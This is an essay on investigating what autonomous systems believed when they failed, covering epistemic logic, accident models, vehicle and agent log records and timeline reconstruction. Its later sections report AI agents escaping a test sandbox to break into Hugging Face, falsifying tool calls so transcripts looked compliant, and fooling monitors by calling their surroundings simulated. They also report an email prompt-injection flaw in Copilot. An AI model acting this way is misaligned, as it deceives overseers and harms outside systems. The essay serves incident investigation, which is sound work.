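# Knowledge gaps in autonomous systems: what happened and what the system believed was happening

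## The real situation, the available information and the system's belief

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a spacecraft's landing software, a self-driving car, and a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses commands and the surrounding software carries them out. Each has only indirect information about its situation. A lander relies on radar and gyroscope readings, a car on its cameras, and an agent on the text of its instructions, the documents it has opened and the output of the tools it has run. If any of that information is wrong, incomplete or out of date, the system can do serious damage even when every part works as its designers intended.

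A *knowledge gap* is a difference between the real state of the world and what the system took that state to be, where the difference is relevant to what the system did. Investigators look for such gaps after air crashes, after the loss of spacecraft and, more recently, after incidents in which AI agents damaged computers they should have left alone. These gaps are hard to identify, partly because everyday statements about what a system believed can mean several things. "The agent thought it was on a test system" may be a claim about what somebody told the agent, what went on inside the model, or what the model wrote, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

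### A deleted database

A hypothetical online shop keeps its live orders in a database called "production" and has a separate test copy that developers can safely change or erase. An engineer asks a software agent to empty the test copy to make room for new test data. The agent finds a connection labeled "orders-test" in a settings file, connects, and lists the tables, which have the same names in both databases. It writes "This is the test copy, so I can safely delete the tables", and deletes them. But somebody had changed the address behind that label during a server move a week earlier, so the agent was connected to production and deleted the shop's live orders.

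The *real state* is how things stood in the environment at the time, regardless of what anyone had told the agent. In this case, the connection led to production. The *available information* is everything that had reached the agent by the time it acted, whether or not the agent used it: the instruction, the settings file and the list of tables. The agent's *belief* is what its internal state represents as true and its behaviour relies on. On the obvious reading of the case, the agent believed that it was connected to the test copy. Its *stated belief* is the sentence it wrote, and the *action* is the delete command sent to the server.

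An investigator cannot infer the real situation, the available information or the agent's belief from one another. If nobody had changed the address, the real situation would have been different and everything else would have been the same. If the list of tables had also shown that the newest order was placed forty seconds earlier, the available information would have pointed to production, but the agent might still have taken the database for the test copy. The agent's written sentence is weaker evidence of its belief than it looks, since a language model may write "test copy" simply because the engineer's request used those words. The deletion is also weak evidence, since an agent that knew it was on production and understood that the shop was closing down would have sent the same command.

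### What the agent was in a position to know

Computer scientists who study distributed systems have an exact way of describing how information limits a system. In a distributed system, computers must coordinate while each one sees only its own messages. The standard account is the 1995 book *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi. As *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* summarises the framework, each agent is at any moment in some *local state*, which holds all the information the agent has access to. Everything else that is relevant belongs to the state of the environment. The environment's state and the agents' local states together make up a *global state*. A *run* is one possible history, a sequence of global states at times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the analysis starts from a set $R$ of all the runs that count as possible.

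The local state of agent $a$ in run $r$ at time $m$ is $r_a(m)$. Two points $(r,m)$ and $(r',m')$ are *indistinguishable* to the agent if $r_a(m) = r'_a(m')$. The agent *knows* a fact $\varphi$ at $(r,m)$ if $\varphi$ is true at every point in $R$ that is indistinguishable from $(r,m)$. In other words, the fact must hold in every situation compatible with the information the agent has received.

The deletion involves two runs.

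| | Connection leads to the test copy | Connection leads to production |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Empty the test copy" | "Empty the test copy" |
| Label in the settings file | orders-test | orders-test |
| Table names | orders, customers, payments | orders, customers, payments |
| *Answer to a query for the newest order* | *14 months ago* | *40 seconds ago* |

Until the agent sends the query in the last row, its local state is the same in both columns. "This is the test copy" is false in the right-hand column, so the agent does not know it in either column, even though it is true in the left-hand one. If the agent deletes the correct database based on this information, it does so by luck.

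The action cannot depend on the difference either. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) models an agent's program as a rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to each local state. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes the deterministic case, in which each set has one member. A deterministic agent that deletes the tables in the left-hand column's situation therefore also deletes them in the right-hand one's. A language model usually samples its output from probabilities it computes, so two runs may turn out differently. But those probabilities come from the same text in both runs, and the model cannot work out from that text which server it is connected to, however carefully it reasons. *Silence* (2018) observes that what may be true in an indistinguishable run can even be a reason to rule out an action.

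Once the query returns an answer, the two local states differ, and the agent can act on the difference. The date of the newest order was *obtainable information*, meaning that the agent did not have it but could have got it with an available check.

*A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications* points out, however, that what a process knows at one point depends in general on which other points are possible. If $R$ also includes runs in which a script feeds the test copy fresh made-up orders all day, "40 seconds ago" fits both columns again, and the agent no longer learns anything from it, even though the answer on its screen is the same. So the claim that "the agent could have known" depends on which situations the investigator regards as live possibilities, and those should be written down so that others can dispute them.

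An agent may also have lost information it once had. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* treats the local state as a complete record of the agent's observations so far, but the general framework does not require this. Language-model agents routinely lose information on long tasks. When the *context* (all the text the model receives for one step) grows too long, the surrounding software may replace the older part with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. A warning that the agent read in its first hour may then be missing from its local state when it performs the deletion. The warning still counts as available information here because it reached the agent, but the investigator has to establish separately what was left of it when the agent acted.

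Knowledge in this sense also differs from belief. According to *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, an agent knows $\varphi$ if the information in its local state implies $\varphi$, whether or not the agent has worked that out. If the list of tables had shown an order from forty seconds ago, and only production could have produced one, the agent would have "known" that it was on production even while everything it did assumed the opposite. Neither people nor language models draw every conclusion that their information supports, and *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) calls the definition problematic for modelling human agents. The definition sets the limit of what a system had grounds to believe, but what it did believe is a separate question of fact.

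### Acting on a model of the world

What a system believes is happening is central to the account of safety developed by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she adopts the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's four conditions for control. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, be able to find out its state, and contain a model of it, which Leveson calls the *process model*. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a great many, but both models contain the same kinds of information: how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can change. The controller uses the model to choose its next action and updates it from feedback.

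Accidents can happen when the process model differs from the real process. Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the model may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback may be incorrect, missing or late. She distinguishes this from cases where the model is right but a bad decision rule leads to the same loss. The distinction matters because better information would have prevented the first kind of accident but not the second.

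Her example of bad feedback is a valve indicator. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel showed that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show only whether power had gone to the valve, so it did not measure the valve's position. Software has many similar indicators. If the agent's database tool prints "Connected to orders-test" by copying the label from the settings file, the message looks like a reading from the server but contains no information about it.

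Feedback can also be correct and clearly visible yet make no difference. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia. The pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart marked with the letter R. One of them typed R into the flight management system, the aircraft's navigation computer. There, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards high ground. Boeing later listed the indications of that turn: a curved path on the map display, if the crew had selected it, a displaced course needle, about 16 degrees of bank on the attitude display, and moving heading indicators. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, objects to how investigators tend to use such a list, because it establishes that the data were physically there but doesn't explain why the crew did not see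 them or read them differently.

Dekker, a human factors specialist, distinguishes data *availability* from data *observability*, and credits the distinction to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994). Available data are those an investigator can show were present. Observable data are those the person could have picked up, given their tasks, goals and focus of attention at the time. In Dekker's method, the investigator first reconstructs how the world looked at each stage, then asks which parts of it people saw and used. He complains that many investigations stop after plotting the instrument readings.

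He was writing about people, who can only look in one place at a time. A language model's whole context enters the computation at every step, but I do not think this guarantees that the model observes everything in it.

An input can be part of a computation without changing the result. The agent opened a log file with a warning on line 4,000, so the warning was available to it, but the log file cannot show whether the warning affected the deletion. For software, then, "observed" has to mean that the information affected what the system went on to compute and do.

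### What "belief" means for a filter and for a language model

The word "belief" suits pilots more naturally than machines. Among machines, it applies most easily to something like a navigation filter, the algorithm in a spacecraft or aircraft that combines sensor readings into running values for position, speed and altitude, which engineers call the *state estimate*. If the altitude variable holds 40 metres while the craft is at 900, and the code that shuts down the engines reads that variable, then the filter's belief is that the craft is at 40 metres. Leveson describes the process model of software the same way, as variables that the algorithm uses to decide on control actions. An investigator who has the memory contents or the telemetry can read the belief directly from them.

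*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) gives a formal account of such beliefs and shows where they differ from knowledge. In its toy example, a self-driving car must decide whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will clear the junction in time, but if it is slow, the two will collide. The self-driving car can perceive colour but not speed, and it has a built-in rule that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. At a distance, its sensor swaps the two colours, so it perceives a slow blue car as red, concludes that the car is fast, and rates the turn as safe. One step later, the sensor works properly and the self-driving car revises its belief in time to drive straight on.

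Rakow represents a belief as the set of alternative realities that the system currently considers possible. A function builds this set from the observations so far and the rules and trusted statements in the system's knowledge base. The set may leave out the actual situation, so the car in her model can be certain of something false. In the framework of Fagin and his co-authors, by contrast, the agent can never rule out the actual situation, because every point is indistinguishable from itself, so whatever the agent knows is true. Rakow (2023) notes in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that a system's "knowledge" is really only hard belief, since the system has no access to the ground truth. She also treats the range of possible beliefs as a design decision. A filter without a variable for some condition cannot be right or wrong about that condition, even when the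 sensors clearly register its effects.

A language model computes millions of numbers, called *activations*, while processing a text. Nobody assigned a meaning to each of them in advance, so there is no variable called "connected to production" for an investigator to check. The model may have represented the database as the test copy, or it may have represented nothing on the matter and deleted the tables because it was asked to. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside such a model meets the standards for belief in the full sense, but an investigator can use the word operationally without settling that dispute. In this operational sense, a model believes that the database is the test copy if its internal state represents this and its behaviour relies on it. This does not imply that the model is conscious. If the deletion relied on that belief, an agent with the opposite belief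 should have behaved differently, for example by stopping or asking the engineer, and an investigator can test this.

The word "belief" is less cautious than "inputs" and "outputs", but without it there would be no way to describe an agent that had the right information and acted as if it did not, or two agents that read the same file and interpreted it differently.

### Six kinds of gap

A wrong or missing belief can come about in different ways, and the remedies differ.

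| Kind of gap | Meaning | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Information absent | Nothing that reached the system showed the real state, and no check open to it would have | Both databases answer every query the agent may send in the same way |
| Obtainable but not sought | A check was open to the system, which did not make it | The agent never asks for the date of the newest order |
| False | Information reached the system and was wrong from the start | The engineer gives the agent the production address by mistake and calls it the test copy |
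| Out of date | The information had been right and the world had changed | The label was correct until the server move |
| Available but unused | Correct information reached the system and made no difference | The list of tables shows an order from forty seconds ago, and nothing the agent does depends on it |
| Recognised but disregarded | The system registered the significance of the information and went ahead | The agent writes that the recent orders suggest production, then deletes the tables |

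More than one row can apply to a single failure. In the original story, the label was out of date and the agent also failed to run a query that would have revealed this. An investigator who considers only the label will recommend better settings files, which is sensible, but the agent will still delete databases based on a label alone.

Whether a system can obtain missing information depends on time as well as access. Rakow mentions a car that has no information on whether the road ahead is slippery. The car cannot stop on the spot to find out, so it has to choose an action without knowing. An agent about to delete a database is rarely under such time pressure, and one more query usually takes only a few seconds.

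The last row needs the most care because two different failures may leave nearly identical records. In one, the agent notes the recent orders but explains them away as test data. It then holds a false belief, which is a knowledge gap in the strict sense. In the other, the agent concludes that it is on production and deletes the tables anyway. Its belief matches the real state, so the explanation must lie in its goals or its decision rule, which is Leveson's other route to an accident.

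Real accidents fit several rows of the table at once. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were warming it up with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop. Leveson writes that everyone involved believed ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Scientists' tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. The operators had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and the alarms and pressure swings they did see looked like those of an ordinary startup.

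Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell installations, without an explosion. Leveson asks whether that experience never entered the company's safety information system, whether it was there but the Moerdijk designers did not check, or whether they knew of it and thought it did not apply to their plant. These possibilities fall in different rows of the table and need different fixes. The accident report does not contain the answers, but Leveson notes that investigators with this view of accidents could have asked the designers and operators for their reasons.

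## Collecting the records and checking that they are complete

Investigators cannot question a crashed lander as they could the designers and operators at Moerdijk, and a language model may retain nothing from an earlier run. They therefore rely almost entirely on records to establish what a machine believed, so the first job after a failure is to preserve those records.

Many recorders erase old data by design. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 over Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours of sound. By the time investigators retrieved the recorder, it had recorded over the whole event. An agent's logs can be lost in a similar way if its *harness*, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and keeps its logs, deletes old logs on a schedule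 or runs the agent on a temporary machine that is deleted when the task ends.

### What vehicle recorders keep and leave out

An airliner carries a voice recorder and a flight data recorder. On a modern American airliner, the data recorder stores at least 25 hours of about 90 kinds of measurement, including altitude, airspeed, the positions of the controls and the autopilot's mode. These measurements are a good record of what the aircraft did, but they show less well what the crew had in front of them. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the recorder kept the airspeed shown on the captain's side and on the standby instrument, but not the airspeed shown on the right-hand side, where the pilot who was flying sat. Investigators had to work out part of what he could see from other evidence.

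Cars have a much smaller device, the *event data recorder*, usually inside the computer that fires the airbags. In the United States, 49 CFR Part 563 sets out what it must store if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. The recording is triggered in a crash when an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder then saves the previous five seconds of speed, accelerator position and brake status (on or off), along with the change of speed in the impact, the driver's seat belt status and the airbag timings.

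The original rule requires two samples per second before the crash, so a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres between samples. A December 2024 amendment lengthens the recording to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten samples per second for future vehicles. The definition excludes video and sound, and the required data do not include the time of day or the location.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's involvement, requires another device, the *data storage system for automated driving*. It logs when the automated system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and the software version. Its main purpose is to show whether the person or the system was driving. In January 2026, the UN's working party on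 automated vehicles approved draft rules for automated driving in general. The rules would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events.

Neither of the two required car recorders has to store what the software perceived. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. The event data recorder shows a steady 60 km/h with no braking until the last half second, and the UN storage system shows that the automated system was in control. These records are consistent with a camera that never picked up the pedestrian, software that mistook him for a traffic sign, or software that classified and located him correctly but predicted that he would stop at the kerb. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the camera images, the list of objects the software had detected at each moment and the path it planned. Manufacturers often log such data, but in their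 own formats and for their own purposes, and an outsider may not know that a particular file exists.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed closing this gap by requiring robots and autonomous systems to carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the relevant internal status of the machine. The internal status is important because it can include what the system believed. If the recorder saves a navigation filter's state estimate many times a second, for example, investigators have little to infer about that belief.

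For an agent built on a language model, the equivalent of a robot's recorded internal status would be the model's activations, which take up far too much space to save at every step of a long task. But the activations depend only on the model and the text it processed, so anyone who has kept the exact text and the exact version of the model can compute them again later, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

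### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows how much can depend on a perception record. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S was driving through Key Largo on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when its driver dropped his phone and reached for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

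Getting records of the car's motion, such as its speed and pedal positions, posed no serious difficulty. The dispute was about what Tesla's engineers call a collision snapshot, a bundle of camera video and data from the Autopilot computer that can show what the software had detected before the impact. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent this bundle to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it did not have the data.

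The plaintiffs hired an outside specialist, who recovered the data from a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's reference to it, so the contents can survive until new data overwrites them. Tesla then found the bundle on its own servers. Its lawyers admitted that the company had handled the matter badly but denied that it had deliberately hidden anything. On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly in punitive damages.

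Whether Tesla's failure was deliberate or careless, investigators without the snapshot would have had to infer what the car perceived from its speed and pedal data. They would also have had no reason to doubt the statement that nothing more existed. It helps to treat "no data found" as a claim that needs its own evidence. A file uploaded by a car leaves traces in at least two places, and a record of the upload can prove that the file existed even after both copies are gone.

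### What to keep from a language-model agent

Nearly everything that reaches a language-model agent's model is text, so it is easy to save, even though the agent has no crash-proof recorder. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records an investigator needs and which causes each record can be used to test. They divide causes into three groups. *System factors* are fixed features of the agent: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) and the harness, which they call scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are the task the agent was given and the tools and information it could use. *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice an input, to understand it, to choose well between options or to carry out the choice.

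Ezell and colleagues define the last group by observable flaws in what an agent writes and does. The group sounds psychological, but they assume nothing about human-like thought. Their table matches records to causes roughly as follows.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | | ✓ | |
| External information, such as web pages and tool results | | ✓ | |
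| Logs of the harness components | ✓ | | |
| Reasoning text, answers and actions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Times, identifiers and other log metadata | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts such as code | ✓ | | |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | ✓ | |
| Software version, random seed and other settings, and access to the model itself | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The records in the last row are mainly useful for rerunning the incident. Much of the value of the others comes from combining them, which the table does not show because it lists each record separately. For example, external information has no tick under cognitive errors because it reveals none by itself. But to establish that an agent overlooked a warning, an investigator needs both the document that contained the warning and a record of the actions that followed. For questions about what the agent believed, the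 investigator needs the input and output of the same step, and a log that keeps only one of them is of little use.

The deleted database from the previous section shows why tool records matter as well. A perfect *transcript*, the stored record of an agent's context, reasoning text, actions and tool results, would contain the label "orders-test" and a message confirming the connection, but not the address behind the label, because the agent never saw it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers retain details of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. Here, that would include the address the connection resolved to on the day. Without that record, if somebody had since corrected the setting, an investigator who looked it up a week later would wrongly conclude that the agent had been on the test copy.

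They also ask developers to keep change logs for every new model version and for the harness. If an agent has run the same job safely for months and then fails, a recent update may be the cause. Even a careful developer's records will lack some facts. For example, an agent that operates a browser may leave only a series of page snapshots, which won't show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

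Ezell and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of an incident with too little on record. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues say Copilot may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Only the first would be a knowledge gap, but the public advisories are consistent with both. Investigators would need the logged input, the model's reasoning text and the history of Microsoft's defences to determine which happened.

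#### How long the records last

Such records contain people's private messages and company secrets, so there are good reasons to delete them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offered some customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep records for a default period and extend it when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

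Extending log retention only helps if somebody notices the failure before the default period ends. If an agent corrupts a company's accounts in March, the company may not find out until the annual audit, long after logs kept for 30 days have been deleted.

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for some systems. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require its provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

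The Act leaves the contents of the log mostly open. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but the Act gives a specific minimum list only for remote biometric identification. A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 while omitting the full input to each step. Many agents also fall outside these duties. A coding agent that empties a shop's database would probably not count as high-risk, and self-driving cars come mainly under vehicle approval law.

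### Building a timeline from outside evidence

Even a complete transcript covers only what reached the agent and what it did in response. To find out what actually happened, an investigator needs evidence from outside the system. After a car crash, this includes tyre marks, damage and footage from nearby cameras. After an incident with a software agent, it includes the logs of the computers it contacted, network records, and the files and accounts it left behind.

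The most thoroughly documented example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff discovered an intruder in their systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model or its operator. Staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models rejected the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

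The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. They were taking a security test in which they had to break into practice software, and they had escaped the closed environment that OpenAI had built for it. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions by recovering logs from an outside computer that the agents had used and matching them with its own platform's logs. The recovered logs record what the agents tried to do, and the platform's logs record what happened on the servers as a result.

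OpenAI's staff were meanwhile investigating separately. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted them to unusual activity inside their research systems, which nothing yet linked to Hugging Face. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Each company's records contained details that were hard to understand on their own but that the other company's records clearly explained.

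This kind of match is strong evidence because neither company wrote its records with the other's in mind. It also depended on somebody having saved the files. OpenAI's responders ended the agents' access, rebuilt compromised machines and removed the attack files from public view. These steps were urgent, but any of them could have destroyed evidence. The responders preserved the contents of the outside account before removing the public copies. On 5 July, after an earlier compromise of the same internal software store, they had also kept a copy of its storage when they took it offline.

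External records are much weaker evidence of the agents' goals. Hugging Face concluded from its timeline that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later read the agents' own reasoning text. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face had the sequence of events largely right, but a search for solutions and a search for clues about the scorer can leave the same entries in a server log.

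#### Putting the clocks in agreement

Records from several sources are only a timeline once they share a clock. A device's clock usually has an offset, meaning it is ahead or behind by some amount, and a drift, meaning it runs slightly fast or slow. Two events that appear in both the device's log and a trusted reference are enough to correct for both. If the device's clock read $c_1$ and $c_2$ at events whose true times were $t_1$ and $t_2$, then a log entry stamped $c$ happened at about

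$$t = t_1 + (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{c - c_1}{c_2 - c_1}$$

Suppose a server's clock read 10:00:00 when the true time was 10:00:40, and 12:00:00 when it was 12:00:46. The clock was 40 seconds slow and lost another six seconds over the two hours, so an entry stamped 11:00:00 belongs at 11:00:43. The formula assumes that the clock drifted steadily. A third shared event can test this, because the formula will give the wrong time for it if somebody reset the clock in between.

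Air accident investigators use radio calls to align their recordings. The flight data recorder logs each press of the transmit switch, the voice recorder captures the words, and the air traffic control recording gives the time. A car's event data recorder gives time only as seconds before the impact. The UN storage system logs when that recorder was triggered, so investigators can align the two records, but its time stamps may be off by a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres.

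This problem was harder with the transcripts from the OpenAI incident, which gave approximate start and end times for each agent's run but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI considered it infeasible to reconstruct those in the time available, so the researchers estimated the times themselves. The transcripts sometimes showed the real time, for example when an agent ran a command that printed the date. The researchers spaced the agent's actions evenly between two such points. This is the formula above with the position in the transcript in place of the clock reading.

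They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Wijk and colleagues point out that the test favours busy stretches of a transcript, where known times are close together, and gives little evidence about accuracy in sparse ones. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for them. The times that agents had read from their environment were correct to within seconds, and the estimates in between to within a few minutes.

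An error of a few minutes matters if the system's environment changed during that time. Suppose the shop's agent sees the time at step 400, 14:02, and again at step 440, 14:12, and deletes the tables at step 410. If every step took the same time, the deletion happened at 14:04:30. The network team's log shows that they switched the label "orders-test" to production at 14:08, so the agent deleted the test copy and something else must have destroyed the live orders. But if step 401 was a nine-minute download, the other 39 steps took a minute in total, and the deletion happened at about 14:11, on production. The transcript has the steps in the right order in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the deletion came before or after the switch, which the agent did not observe, so the transcript alone can't establish the real state at the moment of the deletion.

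### Missing and falsified records

The OpenAI investigation is also the best available example of how an agent's records can fail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an improvised message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

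#### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the computer had run another. The agents did this because they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, and they wanted to look as if they had followed the rules. As Wijk and colleagues understood it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

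Every falsified call the researchers found was a small, obvious trial. In one, a command that should have printed a particular word and then paused returned a different word at once. The same transcripts showed the agents preparing the falsifications, and the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning text. The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none, but their automatic search missed some falsified calls they knew of from other evidence. They add that a sufficiently good falsification might not be detectable from the transcript.

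In the cases described, the agent saw the same false output from the falsified call that the transcript shows. The transcript is therefore wrong about what happened on the computer, but it is still an accurate record of what reached the agent. An investigator studying the agent's beliefs can use it to establish what information the agent had, provided that the real state of the computer comes from another source.

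Lost stretches of activity have a similar effect. The agents' temporary machines were sometimes reset, which removed recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it did not remember sending. For the steps after a reset, the shortened transcript is a fair guide to what the agent had to work with, but the messages it sent before the reset had already gone out, and other agents may have acted on them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that, because of resets, their transcripts are missing 3 to 4 percent of what these agents did after finding the board.

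#### How a sample can reveal a gap

The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, most of them very long, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the researchers used the message board as an independent list. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and tried to find the agent that had written each of the 15. They succeeded for 3, and a more thorough search by OpenAI raised this to 6. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, after allowing for messages that the search had missed.

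OpenAI responded with a much wider set of transcripts, using a simple rule to include any agent that had used the board in the relevant week. The researchers sampled another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had sent 93 of them, the likely agent but not the action for six more, and nothing for the remaining one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set wrote well over 95 percent of the board's messages, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90 percent of the activity.

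The arithmetic roughly supports the first figure. If these agents had written only 95 percent of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message with probability

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.037$$

so the true share is probably higher. This is a statement about messages on that board, however. Agents also communicated through other channels, and a sample from the board cannot measure those. The board itself is not beyond doubt either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but they had no transcripts from the final days.

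The 285 transcripts were also a poor sample for studying what agents typically did or thought, because OpenAI had chosen them for signs of intrusion. The researchers learned only from the wider set that some agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls. Selecting transcripts regardless of signs of wrongdoing gives a larger and less interesting collection, but one that can include behavior that nobody thought to search for.

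Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. This is a serious fault when studying what agents believed, because an agent's account of its situation can end up recorded as fact.

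#### Searching half a billion transcripts

Anthropic, by contrast, needed to find out whether there were incidents it did not know about. After the events at OpenAI, it searched its own records for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during security tests that were meant to be closed off from the internet. It began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and on 30 July it announced three incidents. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to finish the search quickly, and that they missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

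The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security tests. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases is a sensible test, but four cases cannot prove much. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The known cases may also be easier to recognise than unknown ones. The design of the second search is a better reason to trust it. Its first stage required no judgement about what a model had been doing, and it ran over everything, so it did not depend on anyone's belief about which tests had internet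 access. A mistaken belief about that access had caused the incidents.

The second stage did require judgement, and a separate test by Anthropic gives reason for caution about it. Anthropic took the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth and ran new monitors on them that read the model's reasoning text. The monitors missed the worst incident because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Reviewers of old transcripts, whether people or models, can make the same mistake. Reviewers looking for harm should therefore start with the model's actions and their effects on outside systems, and treat the model's description of them as separate evidence.

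### What to hold before making a claim about belief

No investigation will have perfect records, but before writing that a system believed something, an investigator should either have the following records or state which are missing and which explanations that leaves open.

- The complete input to the step at which the system acted, in the form in which it arrived. For a vehicle this means the raw sensor data and the software's list of detected objects. For an agent it means the exact context, including any summary that had replaced earlier text and any document it had retrieved, whose reconstruction is a task of its own.
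- The output of that step and of the earlier ones: reasoning text, commands, results and, where the system has them, stored state estimates.
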